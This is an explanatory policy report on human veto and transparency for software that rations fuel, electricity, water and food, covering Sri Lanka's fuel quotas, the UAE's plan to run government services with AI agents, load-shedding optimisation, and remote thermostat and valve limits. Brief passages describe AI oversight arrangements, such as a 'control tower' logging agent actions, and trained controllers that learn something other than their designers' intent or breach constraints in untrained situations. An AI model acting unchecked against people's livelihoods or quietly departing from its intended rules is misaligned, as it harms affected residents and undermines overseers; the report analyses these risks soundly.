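# Human veto and transparency requirements for AI that allocates energy, water, food and carbon budgets

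## The decisions at issue and the terms used

An allocation algorithm is software that divides a limited public resource among people, places or uses. Governments and utilities use it to ration fuel and electricity, decide who receives food aid or welfare payments, and divide carbon budgets. A carbon budget is the total amount of greenhouse gases that a country, a person or the whole world may emit over a period. Some allocation algorithms consist of little more than a list of quotas and a scanner, while others learn from data or choose their own next step. In either case, people who depend on the resource have reason to ask who can stop the software and how an outsider could find out why it reached a result.

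### A fuel shortage in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka began rationing fuel at 6 a.m. on 15 March 2026. The energy ministry blamed domestic hoarding and the fighting in the Middle East, which had disrupted supply routes, according to Ada Derana's *QR Code system implemented for fuel distribution* (2026). Newsfirst's *Sri Lanka Released 45 Days of Fuel in Nine Days* (2026) reports that the country had just gone through 45 days' supply in nine days. Drivers now needed a registered QR code to buy any fuel. Sri Lanka's Energy Ministry (2026) set a weekly quota for each class of vehicle: 5 litres for a motorcycle, 15 for a car or three-wheeler, 40 for a van, 60 for a bus and 200 for a lorry.

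Dividing a shortage like this takes four decisions, and software can make any of them. One is forecasting need. A flat 60 litres doesn't account for how far a bus runs, and Newsfirst reported that officials were already moving to a bus quota based on distance travelled. Another is ranking the claimants. Sri Lanka put motor vehicles first, and farmers, fishermen and others who use fuel for other purposes initially struggled to get enough, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. The government then let farmers have 15 litres per acre for harvesting and 20 for ploughing without a code. It is quite possible that no official chose to put fishermen behind motorists, since the scheme worked from a register of vehicles, which does not include fishing boats.

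Setting the amounts is a separate decision, which Sri Lankan officials made and announced. Ada Derana's *Weekly fuel quotas increased from midnight today* (2026) reports that six days after the launch, the government raised the car quota from 15 litres to 25 and the bus quota from 60 to 100, and left the lorry quota unchanged. The remaining step is the physical release or refusal of fuel at the pump, where the code check made the refusals. The equivalent in a power shortage is a switch in a substation or a household meter, and in a welfare office it is the payment run.

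### Rules, optimisers, trained models and agents

Sri Lanka's quotas are fixed rules that a person writes and software applies. Anyone with the list can check the result by hand.

An optimiser works from a goal instead. Its designers give it an objective function, which is the quantity to make as small or as large as possible, and a set of constraints, which are conditions every solution must meet even if they worsen the objective. For Sri Lanka's fuel, the objective might be the lowest total loss to the economy, and one constraint might be that every ambulance gets a full tank. A guaranteed minimum, an amount that no allocation may take from a person or household, should be one of the constraints. Without it, the optimiser will leave a village without water whenever that improves the total (the next section gives the mathematics).

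A trained model derives its rule from past data. It might predict next week's diesel demand in each district, or score benefit claims for likelihood of fraud. Nobody writes down how much each fact about a claimant counts, so an official who wants to know why one claim scored high can't simply look up the rule.

AI agents are the newest of these. *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government's official portal, defines agentic AI as AI that can understand a request, analyse information, work out the steps and use available tools to reach a goal. A fuel agent could look up a vehicle's owner, conclude that the registration was doubtful, suspend the code and message the owner, without a programmer having specified that sequence.

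Working systems often combine these. For example, a trained model might forecast demand while an optimiser divides the supply and a fixed rule protects hospitals. Simple systems can also be unsafe. The fishermen's trouble came from a very simple government rule.

### Recommendations, decisions and the power to stop them

Software makes a recommendation when a person must act before it affects anyone. It makes a decision that takes effect by itself when the supply stops, or the payment fails to arrive, unless someone intervenes. The distinction is not always clear. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

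The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are often confused. Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They argue that the two arrangements differ in kind, although an older scale of automation placed them on neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to object.

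When the official is off sick, a gate holds every decision until she returns, while a switch lets them all go through. Which is safer depends on what the software does. If it disconnects people's water, a gate is the cautious choice, because delay leaves the taps running. If it pays out food money, a gate can itself cause harm, because families go unpaid until somebody signs. In a grid emergency, the operator has seconds to shed demand before the whole network fails, so waiting for a signature could black out everyone.

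A person on the loop can oversee a system without watching it live. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring from periodic review and from what they call anticipatory control. In periodic review, a person reads last week's logs and adjusts the system for next week. In anticipatory control, a person sets the bounds before the system runs and revises them later. If a household lost power on Tuesday, periodic review would come too late to help, but a guaranteed minimum set in advance might have kept the power on.

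Any of these labels can apply even when the human does the job badly. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it becomes, so a clerk who approves every file unread is still in the loop. They consider being in the loop typically necessary for real oversight, but insufficient unless the person has the capacity, information and authority to use that position. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a well-known weakness that psychologists call automation bias.

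This report distinguishes vetoes, overrides and appeals. A veto is the power of a named person or body to block an automated decision or stop the whole system. An override replaces one output with a human decision and leaves the system running, as when an engineer reconnects a single clinic. An appeal is a request by the person affected for somebody with authority to reconsider. Sri Lankan drivers could ring a government hotline, 1919, about trouble with the fuel codes, according to Ada Derana's *QR code process to obtain fuel quotas through National Fuel Pass system* (2026), but a hotline is an appeal only if whoever answers can change the result. A veto over a whole system also requires what engineers call a fallback state, a tested, simpler way of running the service when the algorithm stops. Without one, an official who could halt the software only by halting food deliveries would hardly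 ever do it.

### Disclosure and audit

Disclosure is the information an authority publishes about its system, including the rules, the objective and the kinds of data it uses. It may also include an entry in an algorithm register (a public list of the algorithms an authority uses) or an impact assessment (a written study, made before the system is used, of whom it may harm and how the authority will limit the harm). An audit is a test of what the system did to people, in which an auditor examines the records and ideally the system itself.

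Sri Lanka published its fuel quotas in full, but the list could not show whether filling stations honoured them or how many fishermen got no fuel. An auditor would need transaction records and some estimate of need to find that out. The auditor could then count exclusion errors, which are cases where the system wrongly denied fuel to someone entitled to it, or calculate a disparity ratio, which is one group's shortfall as a percentage of its need divided by the same percentage for everyone else. In a hypothetical case where fishermen need 100 litres and receive 40, their shortfall is 60%. If everyone else's shortfall is 30%, the ratio is 2.

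Human veto and transparency both get harder as the software gets more complicated. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) complains of a lack of transparency in government AI, whether an agency builds the model itself or buys it. Buying adds an obstacle because the supplier may claim the model's workings as a trade secret.

### The rights at stake

Six rights come up repeatedly in disputes over allocation. Most of them are older than the software.

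| Right | Main sources | A decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Water | International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), Articles 11 and 12, as its UN committee read them in 2002; UN General Assembly resolution of July 2010 | Closing a household's valve remotely |
| Food | The same covenant, Article 11 | Striking a family off a ration list |
| Social security | The same covenant, Article 9 | Suspending a benefit |
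| Equal treatment | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), Article 26; EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Cutting power to the same districts each time |
| Data protection | EU Charter, Article 8; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Scoring claimants from linked databases |
| A fair procedure | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 14; European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6; national constitutional and administrative law | Refusing aid without reasons or a hearing |

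Neither covenant has a separate article on electricity. The UN convention on discrimination against women (1979) mentions it in a clause on rural living conditions. Otherwise, lawyers mostly argue for a right to electricity as part of the rights to housing, health or an adequate standard of living.

A person's ability to enforce these rights depends heavily on where she lives. The covenant on economic and social rights calls for states to realise them progressively, within available resources, and many national courts will not hear a claim that rests on it alone. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to sufficient food, water and social security, and people have sued to enforce it. But in the *Mazibuko* case of 2009, the Constitutional Court upheld Johannesburg's free allowance of 6,000 litres of water per household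 per month and declined to set a minimum quantity itself. Even an enforceable right to water therefore doesn't automatically give a programmer a number to use as a constraint.

Procedural rights are often easier to enforce. The US Constitution contains no right to welfare, yet the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off a recipient's payments. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a human in the loop, and they argue that human oversight under the EU's AI Act is a different arrangement.

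### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's official statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI models can now carry out a series of actions without human intervention and would become the government's "executive partner". The roles the statement gives people are mostly in carrying out the change: a deputy prime minister oversees it, a taskforce drives it, employees train for it, and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The statement mentions no official with the power to stop an agent and no way for residents to appeal.

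Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in a commentary that same month. They argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can reach thousands before anyone notices. Because an agent builds each step on the one before, they add, the error may be untraceable by the time the harm appears. The citizen must then prove that the machine was wrong, which is hardest for people who lack money, time or fluency in the language. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric". Their evidence comes from earlier benefit systems in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, none of which used agents in the present sense. It supports the worry about weak appeals fairly well, but the claim that agents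 will make matters worse is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The government's actions since then look more cautious than the April language. In May, The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) described the first four agents, which mostly help staff in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. In October the minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, said officials had mapped all government services and ruled out about 30% of them because the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him as calling any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and humans and other agents audit it.

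Read literally, the red line would keep agents away from nearly every decision this report covers, since losing food aid or water plainly affects a livelihood. But it is a minister's remark on a conference panel, and Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes him as saying it applied "especially at this point", which leaves room to change it. The control tower, as he described it, is a form of human on the loop. Logs and audits can reveal a bad decision, but a person can block it before it takes effect only if they see it in time and have the authority to stop it. The reports also differ on who accepted responsibility. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution that deploys an agent answers for harm to a citizen, while *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, attributes nearly the same words to Gabon's digital minister, who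 sat on the same panel.

It is also unclear what counts towards the half. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, a finance-sector technology chief said that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, and that trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy the Cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, a looser phrase than April's. The strategy also aims to at least halve the time government operations take.

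The hardest cases may be among the services that look safe. Al Olama gave the renewal of documents, including passports, as an example of a low-risk task that suits an agent. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh had already used almost the same task as a warning. In their example, a migrant worker applies to renew his residency, the system cannot parse his employer's filings, and the refusal leaves him effectively undocumented. Approving a renewal does little harm even when the agent is wrong, but a refusal can make a man lose his job, and a ministry that sorts its services by name will put both decisions in the same category.

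## How an algorithm divides a shortage

In a shortage, an optimiser determines who goes without by adding up the harm each possible allocation would cause. Engineers have studied this most closely for electricity, but the same calculation works for water, food aid or a carbon budget.

### The basic problem

Suppose a utility has to cut power to several districts. For each district i, let dᵢ be its need, mᵢ its guaranteed minimum, cᵢ the cut, and vᵢ the harm that planners assume each unit of cuts does there. If the shortage is S units in all, the optimiser has to

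minimise v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ

while keeping c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ equal to S, and every cᵢ between 0 and dᵢ − mᵢ.

The sum is the objective function and the conditions after it are the constraints. With no other constraints, anyone can solve this by hand by cutting the district with the lowest v to its minimum, then the next lowest, and so on until the cuts add up to S.

Suppose districts A and B each need 60 units and the supply is 90, a shortage of 30. Planners have set v at 10 in A and 4 in B, perhaps because A has more factories. With no guaranteed minimum, the optimiser takes all 30 units from B, which leaves B with half of what it needs and keeps the weighted shortage to 30 × 4 = 120. The split would be the same if v in B were 9.9, since it depends only on which district has the higher v.

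With a minimum of 40 in each district, neither can lose more than 20. B loses 20, A loses 10, and total harm rises to 80 + 100 = 180. Guaranteeing B its minimum adds 60 because it moves ten units of cuts to A, where each unit does 6 more harm. Equal cuts of 15 would bring the total to 210.

These results depend on the figure of 4 units of harm for each unit cut from B. If the true figure is 12, taking everything from B does 360 units of harm, the version with minimums does 340, and equal cuts do 330. This reverses the ranking, but the software would still show 120 units of harm for taking everything from B, which is now the worst of the three options.

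If the supply falls to 70, the shortage is 50, but the minimums allow cuts of at most 20 in each district, or 40 in all. No set of cuts meets every condition, so the optimiser stops with an "infeasible" error. Someone must decide in advance which condition to relax. Both districts might drop to 35, or B might keep its 40 because more of its residents depend on medical equipment. If nobody has decided, the outcome will depend on the programmer's default or on what an engineer in the control room decides at the time.

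A real grid adds constraints for every line and generator. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) sets out the problem this way for a damaged network, counting every unit of lost load equally wherever it falls. According to the paper, grid operators routinely use some variant of this method, both to restore power and to carry out deliberate shutoffs. If v is equal in A and B, every way of splitting the 30 units gives the same total, so nothing in the objective favours 15 each over 30 from B. In practice, the wiring often determines the split. In the case studies in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024), certain points on the grid ran a far higher risk of cuts than others after a generator failed. Adding an equity term to the objective spread the cuts out, though it could slightly increase their total.

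Utilities also can't always cut a district by exactly 15 units. *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* (Baghel, Levit and Segal-Halevi, 2022) describes how utilities in developing countries commonly disconnect entire regions. If A and B use power evenly through the day, a cut of 15 units out of 60 means six hours without power, and a guaranteed minimum of 40 means 16 hours of supply, which is little help to someone on a ventilator. The paper adds that the same outage is worse for households that need more electricity during those hours, and it treats the day's supply as a cake to divide fairly among households.

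### The value of lost load

Electricity planners have a standard estimate, the value of lost load, that can serve as v. It is the monetary value of a unit of electricity that customers wanted but did not get. For a factory, a planner can start from the output it loses. Households are harder because what they lose, such as an evening with the lights on, has no price separate from the electricity, so researchers usually ask people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical outage.

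Matsubara, Mae and Matsuhashi (2025) estimated the cost of a two-hour summer outage in Japan. They combined survey answers with data on actual demand to convert a price per outage into a price per kilowatt-hour. The result was 501.1 yen for an expected outage and 559.9 yen for a sudden one. On those figures, warning people reduces the harm by about a tenth, which is a good reason to publish a schedule of cuts.

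Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Two households might each keep insulin in the fridge and each face losing one kilowatt-hour. One would pay 2,000 yen to keep the fridge running. The other has 400 yen to last until payday, so it can't offer more than that. An optimiser that used these amounts as v would cut off the poorer household first, although the insulin would spoil equally in both homes.

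PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) argues that the usual measures consistently underestimate the harm outages do to disadvantaged communities. Analysts often base their estimates on income and property values, so an hour of a poor person's time or damage to a cheap house automatically counts for less. Survey evidence is consistent with this concern. *Are Blackout Days Free of Charge?* found that household income was one of the main factors explaining differences in how much families in the urban Dominican Republic would pay for better service. In Nepal, households would pay an average of 123 rupees ($1.11) a month for a more reliable supply, according to Alberini, Steinbuks and Timilsina's *How Valuable is the Reliability of Residential Electricity Supply in Low-Income Countries?* It is hard to tell how much that figure reflects mild inconvenience and how much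 it reflects inability to pay.

The bias is not inevitable. Poor households tend to use less electricity, so a family that would pay half as much to avoid an outage but loses half as many kilowatt-hours has the same value per kilowatt-hour as its richer neighbour. Researchers can also ask what compensation people would accept for an outage, which isn't limited by what they can afford. Another option is to use a single value for everyone. According to Impact Research, Great Britain uses one that can represent either willingness to pay or willingness to accept compensation. A uniform value stops rich districts from gaining priority because their residents would pay more, but it gives no extra protection to a household that needs to refrigerate insulin.

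Planners often use these values to decide how much to spend on the grid and where. A bias in the values causes damage slowly, as upgrades go to richer areas. If a utility used the same values in the program that chooses which districts to disconnect during a shortage, the damage would be immediate.

### Rules for sharing the cuts

Minimising total cost is only one way to divide a shortage. A utility could cut everyone by the same percentage, or protect whoever is worst off before considering anyone else. With a shortage of 30 units, the two-district example comes out like this:

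| Rule | Cut in A | Cut in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost, no minimum | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Lowest total cost, minimum of 40 each | 10 | 20 | 180 |
| Equal proportional cuts | 15 | 15 | 210 |
| Least harm to the harder-hit district | 8.6 | 21.4 | 171 |

Equal proportional cuts don't need v, so a bad estimate of harm can't distort them. Residents can also check them with a calculator. But a household that runs a fridge and two lamps can't give up a quarter of its electricity as easily as one that heats a swimming pool. And if the utility measures need by past use, the heaviest users keep the most.

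Protecting the worst-off first, which economists call max-min fairness, means making the lowest outcome as good as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The result depends on how the utility measures "worst off". If it uses the share of need met, A and B each lose 15, as with proportional cuts. If it uses harm, it has to equalise 10 × the cut in A and 4 × the cut in B, which gives the cuts of 8.6 and 21.4 in the table. B then receives 38.6 units, less than the guaranteed minimum of 40. A rule that favours the worst-off therefore does not replace a guaranteed minimum, at least while the measure of harm is open to doubt.

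Strict equality and max-min fairness give different results when there is a physical limit on what one group can receive. Suppose there are 90 units to divide between A and B, but a damaged line can carry only 30 to B. Strict equality would limit A to 30 as well, leaving 30 unused. Max-min fairness would give B 30 and A the other 60, because giving A less would not get any more to B.

Some statistical measures of inequality have the same defect as strict equality. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, give an example with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Two households that get 1 unit each score 0, while two that get 2 and 1 score one third. A program designed to minimise the index would therefore take a unit from the household with 2 and give it to nobody.

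Matt and colleagues also object to adding up harm across homes, because nobody knows whether a kilowatt matters more in one house than in the next. They prefer a rule from bargaining theory, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each household has a guaranteed fallback and an amount it would get if it didn't have to share. The program calculates what fraction of the gap between the two each household's allocation covers, and makes the smallest fraction as large as it can. If A and B each needed 60 units and were guaranteed 30 and 40, with 90 units to share, A would get 42 and B 48, which covers 40% of the gap for each.

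That calculation doesn't use v, which is a real gain. People would argue instead about the size of the guarantees, which is probably the right thing to argue about. But the method needs a fallback that the system can deliver to everyone at once. The paper applies the method to limits on household solar output, where the fallback can be zero. A guaranteed minimum of drinking water has to be more than zero, so in a bad enough drought the method fails just as the optimiser did with 70 units.

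### Rooftop solar in Australia

In Australia, these rules already conflict over how to share limited capacity on local power lines. When many homes export solar power at midday, the voltage rises, especially at the end of the line furthest from the transformer. Networks used to set a fixed cap on exports, such as 5 kW per phase of the home's connection. Some now use dynamic operating envelopes, which are limits on each home's exports and imports that change with network conditions. A home that has to export less loses some income, which is much less serious than losing its own supply, but the trade-off between total output and equal treatment is unusually easy to measure in this case.

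The University of Melbourne's *Fairness in Dynamic Operating Envelope Objective Functions* (2023) compared six ways of setting customers' export limits, using models of a city, a suburban and a regional network. One maximised total exports, and four built in some form of equal treatment. Those four allocated customers less capacity than maximising exports did, by an average of 9 to 18% of their systems' total capacity in the city, 10 to 30% in the suburb and 18 to 30% in the region. However, maximising exports often left at least one customer with no export capacity.

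These figures describe the worst moments, because the team modelled peak generation and counted only cases where the network was full. For most of the day the network has room for everyone, and nearly all the rules give the same result. The penalty also varies with the network and the rule. In *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026), the strictest fairness setting shrank the average range of permitted exports and imports by about 14% compared with a looser one.

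Equal treatment can also produce unfair results. One of the Melbourne rules cut every system by the same number of kilowatts. A 3 kW cut, for example, leaves an 8 kW system with 5 kW and a 3 kW system with nothing. In the crowded regional network, the rule left some of the smaller systems with nothing, and it scored 25% worse on a standard fairness index than maximising exports did.

The Melbourne team recommended maximising exports by default, arguing that more cheap solar power could lower prices for all customers, including those without panels. This is a serious argument, but the team did not model the effect on household bills, and the burden would fall on people who happen to live at the far end of the line.

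Australian networks have mostly chosen equal shares instead. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026) reports that Energex in Queensland divides the available capacity equally among connected sites and updates the limits every five minutes. SA Power Networks in South Australia also starts with equal shares, then returns whatever a home can't use to a common pool for the others. Equal shares are simple and transparent, and they don't require detailed knowledge of the low-voltage wiring, which networks often lack. But the shares can be very small. On a simulated line where 90 homes had solar panels with 5 kVA inverters, each home could export only about 1.07 kW.

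Sharing in proportion to panel size would reflect what people have invested. But Nimalsiri and colleagues point out that richer households tend to own bigger systems, so this method gives them more of a common resource.

Nimalsiri and colleagues propose asking each home how much it wants to export, then minimising the sum of the squared shortfalls. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. Homes at the end of the line still lose the most, because their exports push the voltage over the limit first, so the method adds weights for a home's position on the line and its past losses. They also suggest paying any home that gets less than an equal share. Compensation makes sense when the loss is a few dollars of solar income, but it would be a poor remedy for a family whose water had stopped.

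### Rights as constraints and rights as weights

A government that wants to protect district B can write B's right as a constraint, such as the minimum of 40 units, or as a weight, by raising v for B above 4. The two methods have very different effects.

If the government raises B's weight from 4 to 9, B still loses all 30 units, because 9 is less than 10. If it raises the weight to 11, B loses nothing and A loses all 30. At exactly 10, every possible split scores the same. So no weight reliably produces the result that the constraint gave, where B lost 20 units and A lost 10.

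The University of Melbourne team found this problem in a simple model of one line with a battery near the transformer, a solar-and-battery system in the middle and solar panels at the far end. To favour renewables, they gave the battery a weight of 1, the combined system 2 and the panels 3, but the allocation was the same as with no weights. When they raised the panels' weight to 4, the combined system lost its entire 7.5 kW, the panels gained only 3.98 kW, and the battery kept everything it had despite having the lowest weight. The share of renewable capacity in use, which the policy was meant to raise, fell from 61% to 54%, and nobody could have predicted this without a model of the wires.

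An objective with squared cuts, like the one in Nimalsiri and colleagues' proposal, avoids these sudden jumps because it penalizes each further unit taken from a district more than the last. It is probably also more realistic, since a home usually suffers more from losing its last kilowatt-hour than its first. But if the right has only a finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere will still outweigh B's loss.

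Gains elsewhere cannot override a constraint in this way, but there can still be pressure to loosen it. Many solvers calculate how much the total would improve if a constraint were one unit looser. In the two-district example, lowering B's minimum by one unit would improve the total by 6, and an official with a budget to meet will notice that.

A larger drawback of a constraint is that the program has no solution when supply is too low to meet it. Engineers often replace the constraint with a heavy penalty, which is a weight. Suppose the program adds a penalty of 100 for every unit that a district falls below 40. At a supply of 90, both districts still get at least 40. At 70, the program can now produce an allocation, giving 40 to A and 30 to B. The penalty is the same in both districts, so the earlier figures of 10 and 4 determine that B takes the whole shortfall. Quite possibly nobody intended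 this, and the program shows no error message.

Operators need an answer within seconds, so a penalty is a defensible choice. It is better to write a second rule in advance, for instance that both districts fall together to 35, and to alert a person whenever the program uses that rule.

The same choice arises for fairness in general. *Sharing the Load* (2022), on power shutoffs to prevent wildfires, treats fairness as a weight. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the importance of limiting the total power cut relative to distributing the cuts fairly, and the fairness measure takes account of cuts on earlier days. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) makes efficiency the constraint instead. Its method protects the solar owner who has lost the largest share of output over time, as long as the total loss stays within a set margin of the lowest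 possible. The public can debate "we will waste up to 5% more to protect the worst-off" much more easily than "we have set the parameter to 0.3".

A low total can also hide an uneven division of the cuts. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a day of power cuts with a controller whose weights put customers with medical or accessibility needs at a disadvantage. Those customers lost 49.72 of the 76.51 megawatt-hours cut. Under a substitute rule that capped their share of the cuts and reserved certain feeders, they lost 14.22 of the same total. The data were synthetic and Mushkani held the total fixed by design, so the simulation can't show whether a fairer division would increase the total on a real grid. But an authority that published only the total could report the same figure in both cases and omit how much of it fell on these customers.

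### Trained controllers

An auditor can at least ask for an optimiser's list of weights and constraints, but a trained controller may have no such list. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the controller runs through thousands of simulated shortages and gets a score after each one. Training adjusts its internal numbers until the scores improve. The scoring reflects the designers' priorities, but in a real shortage the controller runs on a large set of numbers, none of which stands for district B.

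In a trained controller, a right written as a weight is hard to find because training has blended it with everything else. An auditor would need the scoring formula, and even that would show only what the designers rewarded, which may differ slightly from what the controller learned. A right written as a constraint may no longer be one, because designers often turn limits into penalties in the score. The guaranteed minimum then becomes another weight and is just as hard to audit. The controller may also meet the minimum in the kinds of shortage it trained on but break it in a kind it did not train on.

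There is little direct evidence on trained controllers that divide power. Mushkani remarks in passing that reinforcement-learning controllers for traffic lights can bias service when they lack explicit constraints. The concern rests mostly on how the training works, which is a fairly solid basis.

An auditor can still test such a controller from outside by running it through many made-up shortages and recording who loses what. This can find a breach but can't prove that none will happen. A stronger protection is to put a fixed check between the controller and the switches. If the controller's schedule would leave B with 35 units, the check blocks it or replaces it with one that leaves B 40. This makes the minimum a constraint again, in a few lines of code that anyone with access can read. Somebody still has to decide in advance what the check does when there isn't enough to meet every minimum.

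Even a fixed check can go wrong if a trained model supplies one of its numbers. Suppose the minimum is two-thirds of a district's forecast need. With a forecast of 60 units, B is guaranteed 40. If the model lowers the forecast to 50, B's guarantee drops to about 33, even though the rule hasn't changed. A model trained on past consumption will tend to underestimate need in poor districts, because a family that sits in the dark to save money appears in the data as one that needs very little electricity.

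## Remote limits on household electricity and water

A utility that can only disconnect whole districts has to cut off the person on a ventilator along with the neighbour who is heating a swimming pool. Equipment in the home lets a utility turn down one air conditioner, slow one car charger or close one water valve, and leave everything else running.

The case for remote limits is strong in an electricity shortage. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, so unless someone reduces demand in an orderly way, the operator has to cut off whole blocks of customers. Making some houses a few degrees warmer is much better than a blackout. The same applies within a single street, where too many cars charging at once can blow a fuse in the local substation and leave every home without power. Limits on water usually aim to save it and to stop households from running up bills they can't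 pay. These are good aims, but they are usually less urgent than protecting an overloaded cable, so there is time to send a letter and hold a hearing first.

### How a limit reaches the home

When a utility decides that it is short of power, it sends a signal over the internet to the smart thermostats in its programme. Each thermostat then raises its temperature setting, or runs the air conditioner for only part of each hour, and displays a message. The resident can normally press a button to cancel. In Minnesota, Xcel Energy's events typically ran between 3 and 7 p.m. from June to August, according to the utility's *Data Request No. 1-24 Attachment A*.

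A prepaid water meter stores an allowance, counts the litres used and closes a valve when the allowance and any credit run out, without needing a signal. Nobody at the utility decides to cut off a particular household that day, so there is no decision for an official to veto.

| System | What starts the limit | What the equipment does | Can the resident cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcel's thermostats, Colorado | The utility calls an event | Holds the thermostat at a higher setting | Usually, but not in an emergency |
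| Section 14a, Germany | The local network is close to overload | Turns a large device down, to 4.2 kW at the lowest | No, but some can choose which device to turn down |
| Prepaid meter, Johannesburg | The free water and any credit run out | Closes the valve | Only by buying credit |
| Water management device, Cape Town | The day's allowance runs out | Closes the valve until the next day | No |

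### Xcel's locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, when temperatures around Denver were above 90°F (32°C), Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for several hours. All were enrolled in AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that reduces air conditioning when demand is high. Xcel blamed the heat, heavy use of air conditioners and an unexpected outage in Pueblo, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

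Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C) on social media. If those reports are right, some homes became hotter than the locked setting, because indoor temperature also depends on the insulation and the condition of the air conditioner. Denver7 reported a week later that Lisa Bledsoe, whose house in Greeley reached 80°F, had thought her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a repair visit. The technician found nothing wrong with it.

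Members had received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. They could opt out of an event at any time except in rare system emergencies, according to the television station WPXI. Xcel had never used that exception in the programme's six years, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022). But in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), a reply to South Dakota's utility regulator, Xcel had said it could call mandatory AC Rewards events there if the regional grid operator required them.

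It is hard to judge whether the lock prevented a blackout without knowing how much demand it removed and how much spare capacity Xcel had left. The complaints did not persuade Xcel to renounce such locks, and a week later Denver7 reported that the company might use its air-conditioning controls more often. In a later hot spell, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Colorado customers to save power voluntarily from 3 to 10 p.m., partly by setting thermostats to 78°F or higher, about where it had locked Talarico's. An appeal like this can reach every customer, but the utility can't know in advance how many will respond. The appeal also doesn't show that Xcel has given up the power to lock thermostats, since a utility can use both.

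### Consent years after sign-up

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, defended the lock by saying that customers had chosen to join and agreed to give up some control. This is a reasonable defence, because a grid operator can't rely on a reduction that everybody is free to cancel when people are most likely to cancel on the hottest day. South Dakota's regulator had asked why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove those customers from the programme.

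However, after six summers in which the button always worked, customers had come to expect that it would. Talarico told Denver7 he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Since signing up, a customer may also have had a baby, taken in an elderly parent or started a medicine that makes heat dangerous, and a partner or tenant may never have seen the terms. Only people who knew about the lockout condition and remembered it could object by leaving the program, and under the Minnesota terms anyone who left within 12 months lost the $75 sign-up credit, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019).

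A customer who signs up for remote thermostat control has probably agreed to an uncomfortable afternoon. Signing up is a much weaker justification for keeping someone with a heart condition in a room at 88°F, especially for $25 a year. A utility can address most of this problem at low cost by reminding customers of the emergency clause every spring, showing on the thermostat when the lock will end, and releasing anyone who reports a medical need. If 300 of 22,000 homes asked for release, almost 99% would still remain in the event.

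### Section 14a in Germany

Germany relies much less on consent. Section 14a of its Energy Industry Act covers heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW. Under rules from the federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2023), owners who connect one from 2024 onwards must let the network operator reduce the power it draws. Older devices are permanently exempt unless they already had a load control agreement.

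In exchange, the operator can no longer refuse or delay a connection because the local network is full. It may reduce a device's power only under an acute threat of damage or overload, only while the overload lasts, and never below 4.2 kW. At that level a heat pump still runs, and most cars can charge enough in two hours to drive 50 km. The limit doesn't apply to the household's ordinary electricity use, so the lights, fridge and cooker stay on.

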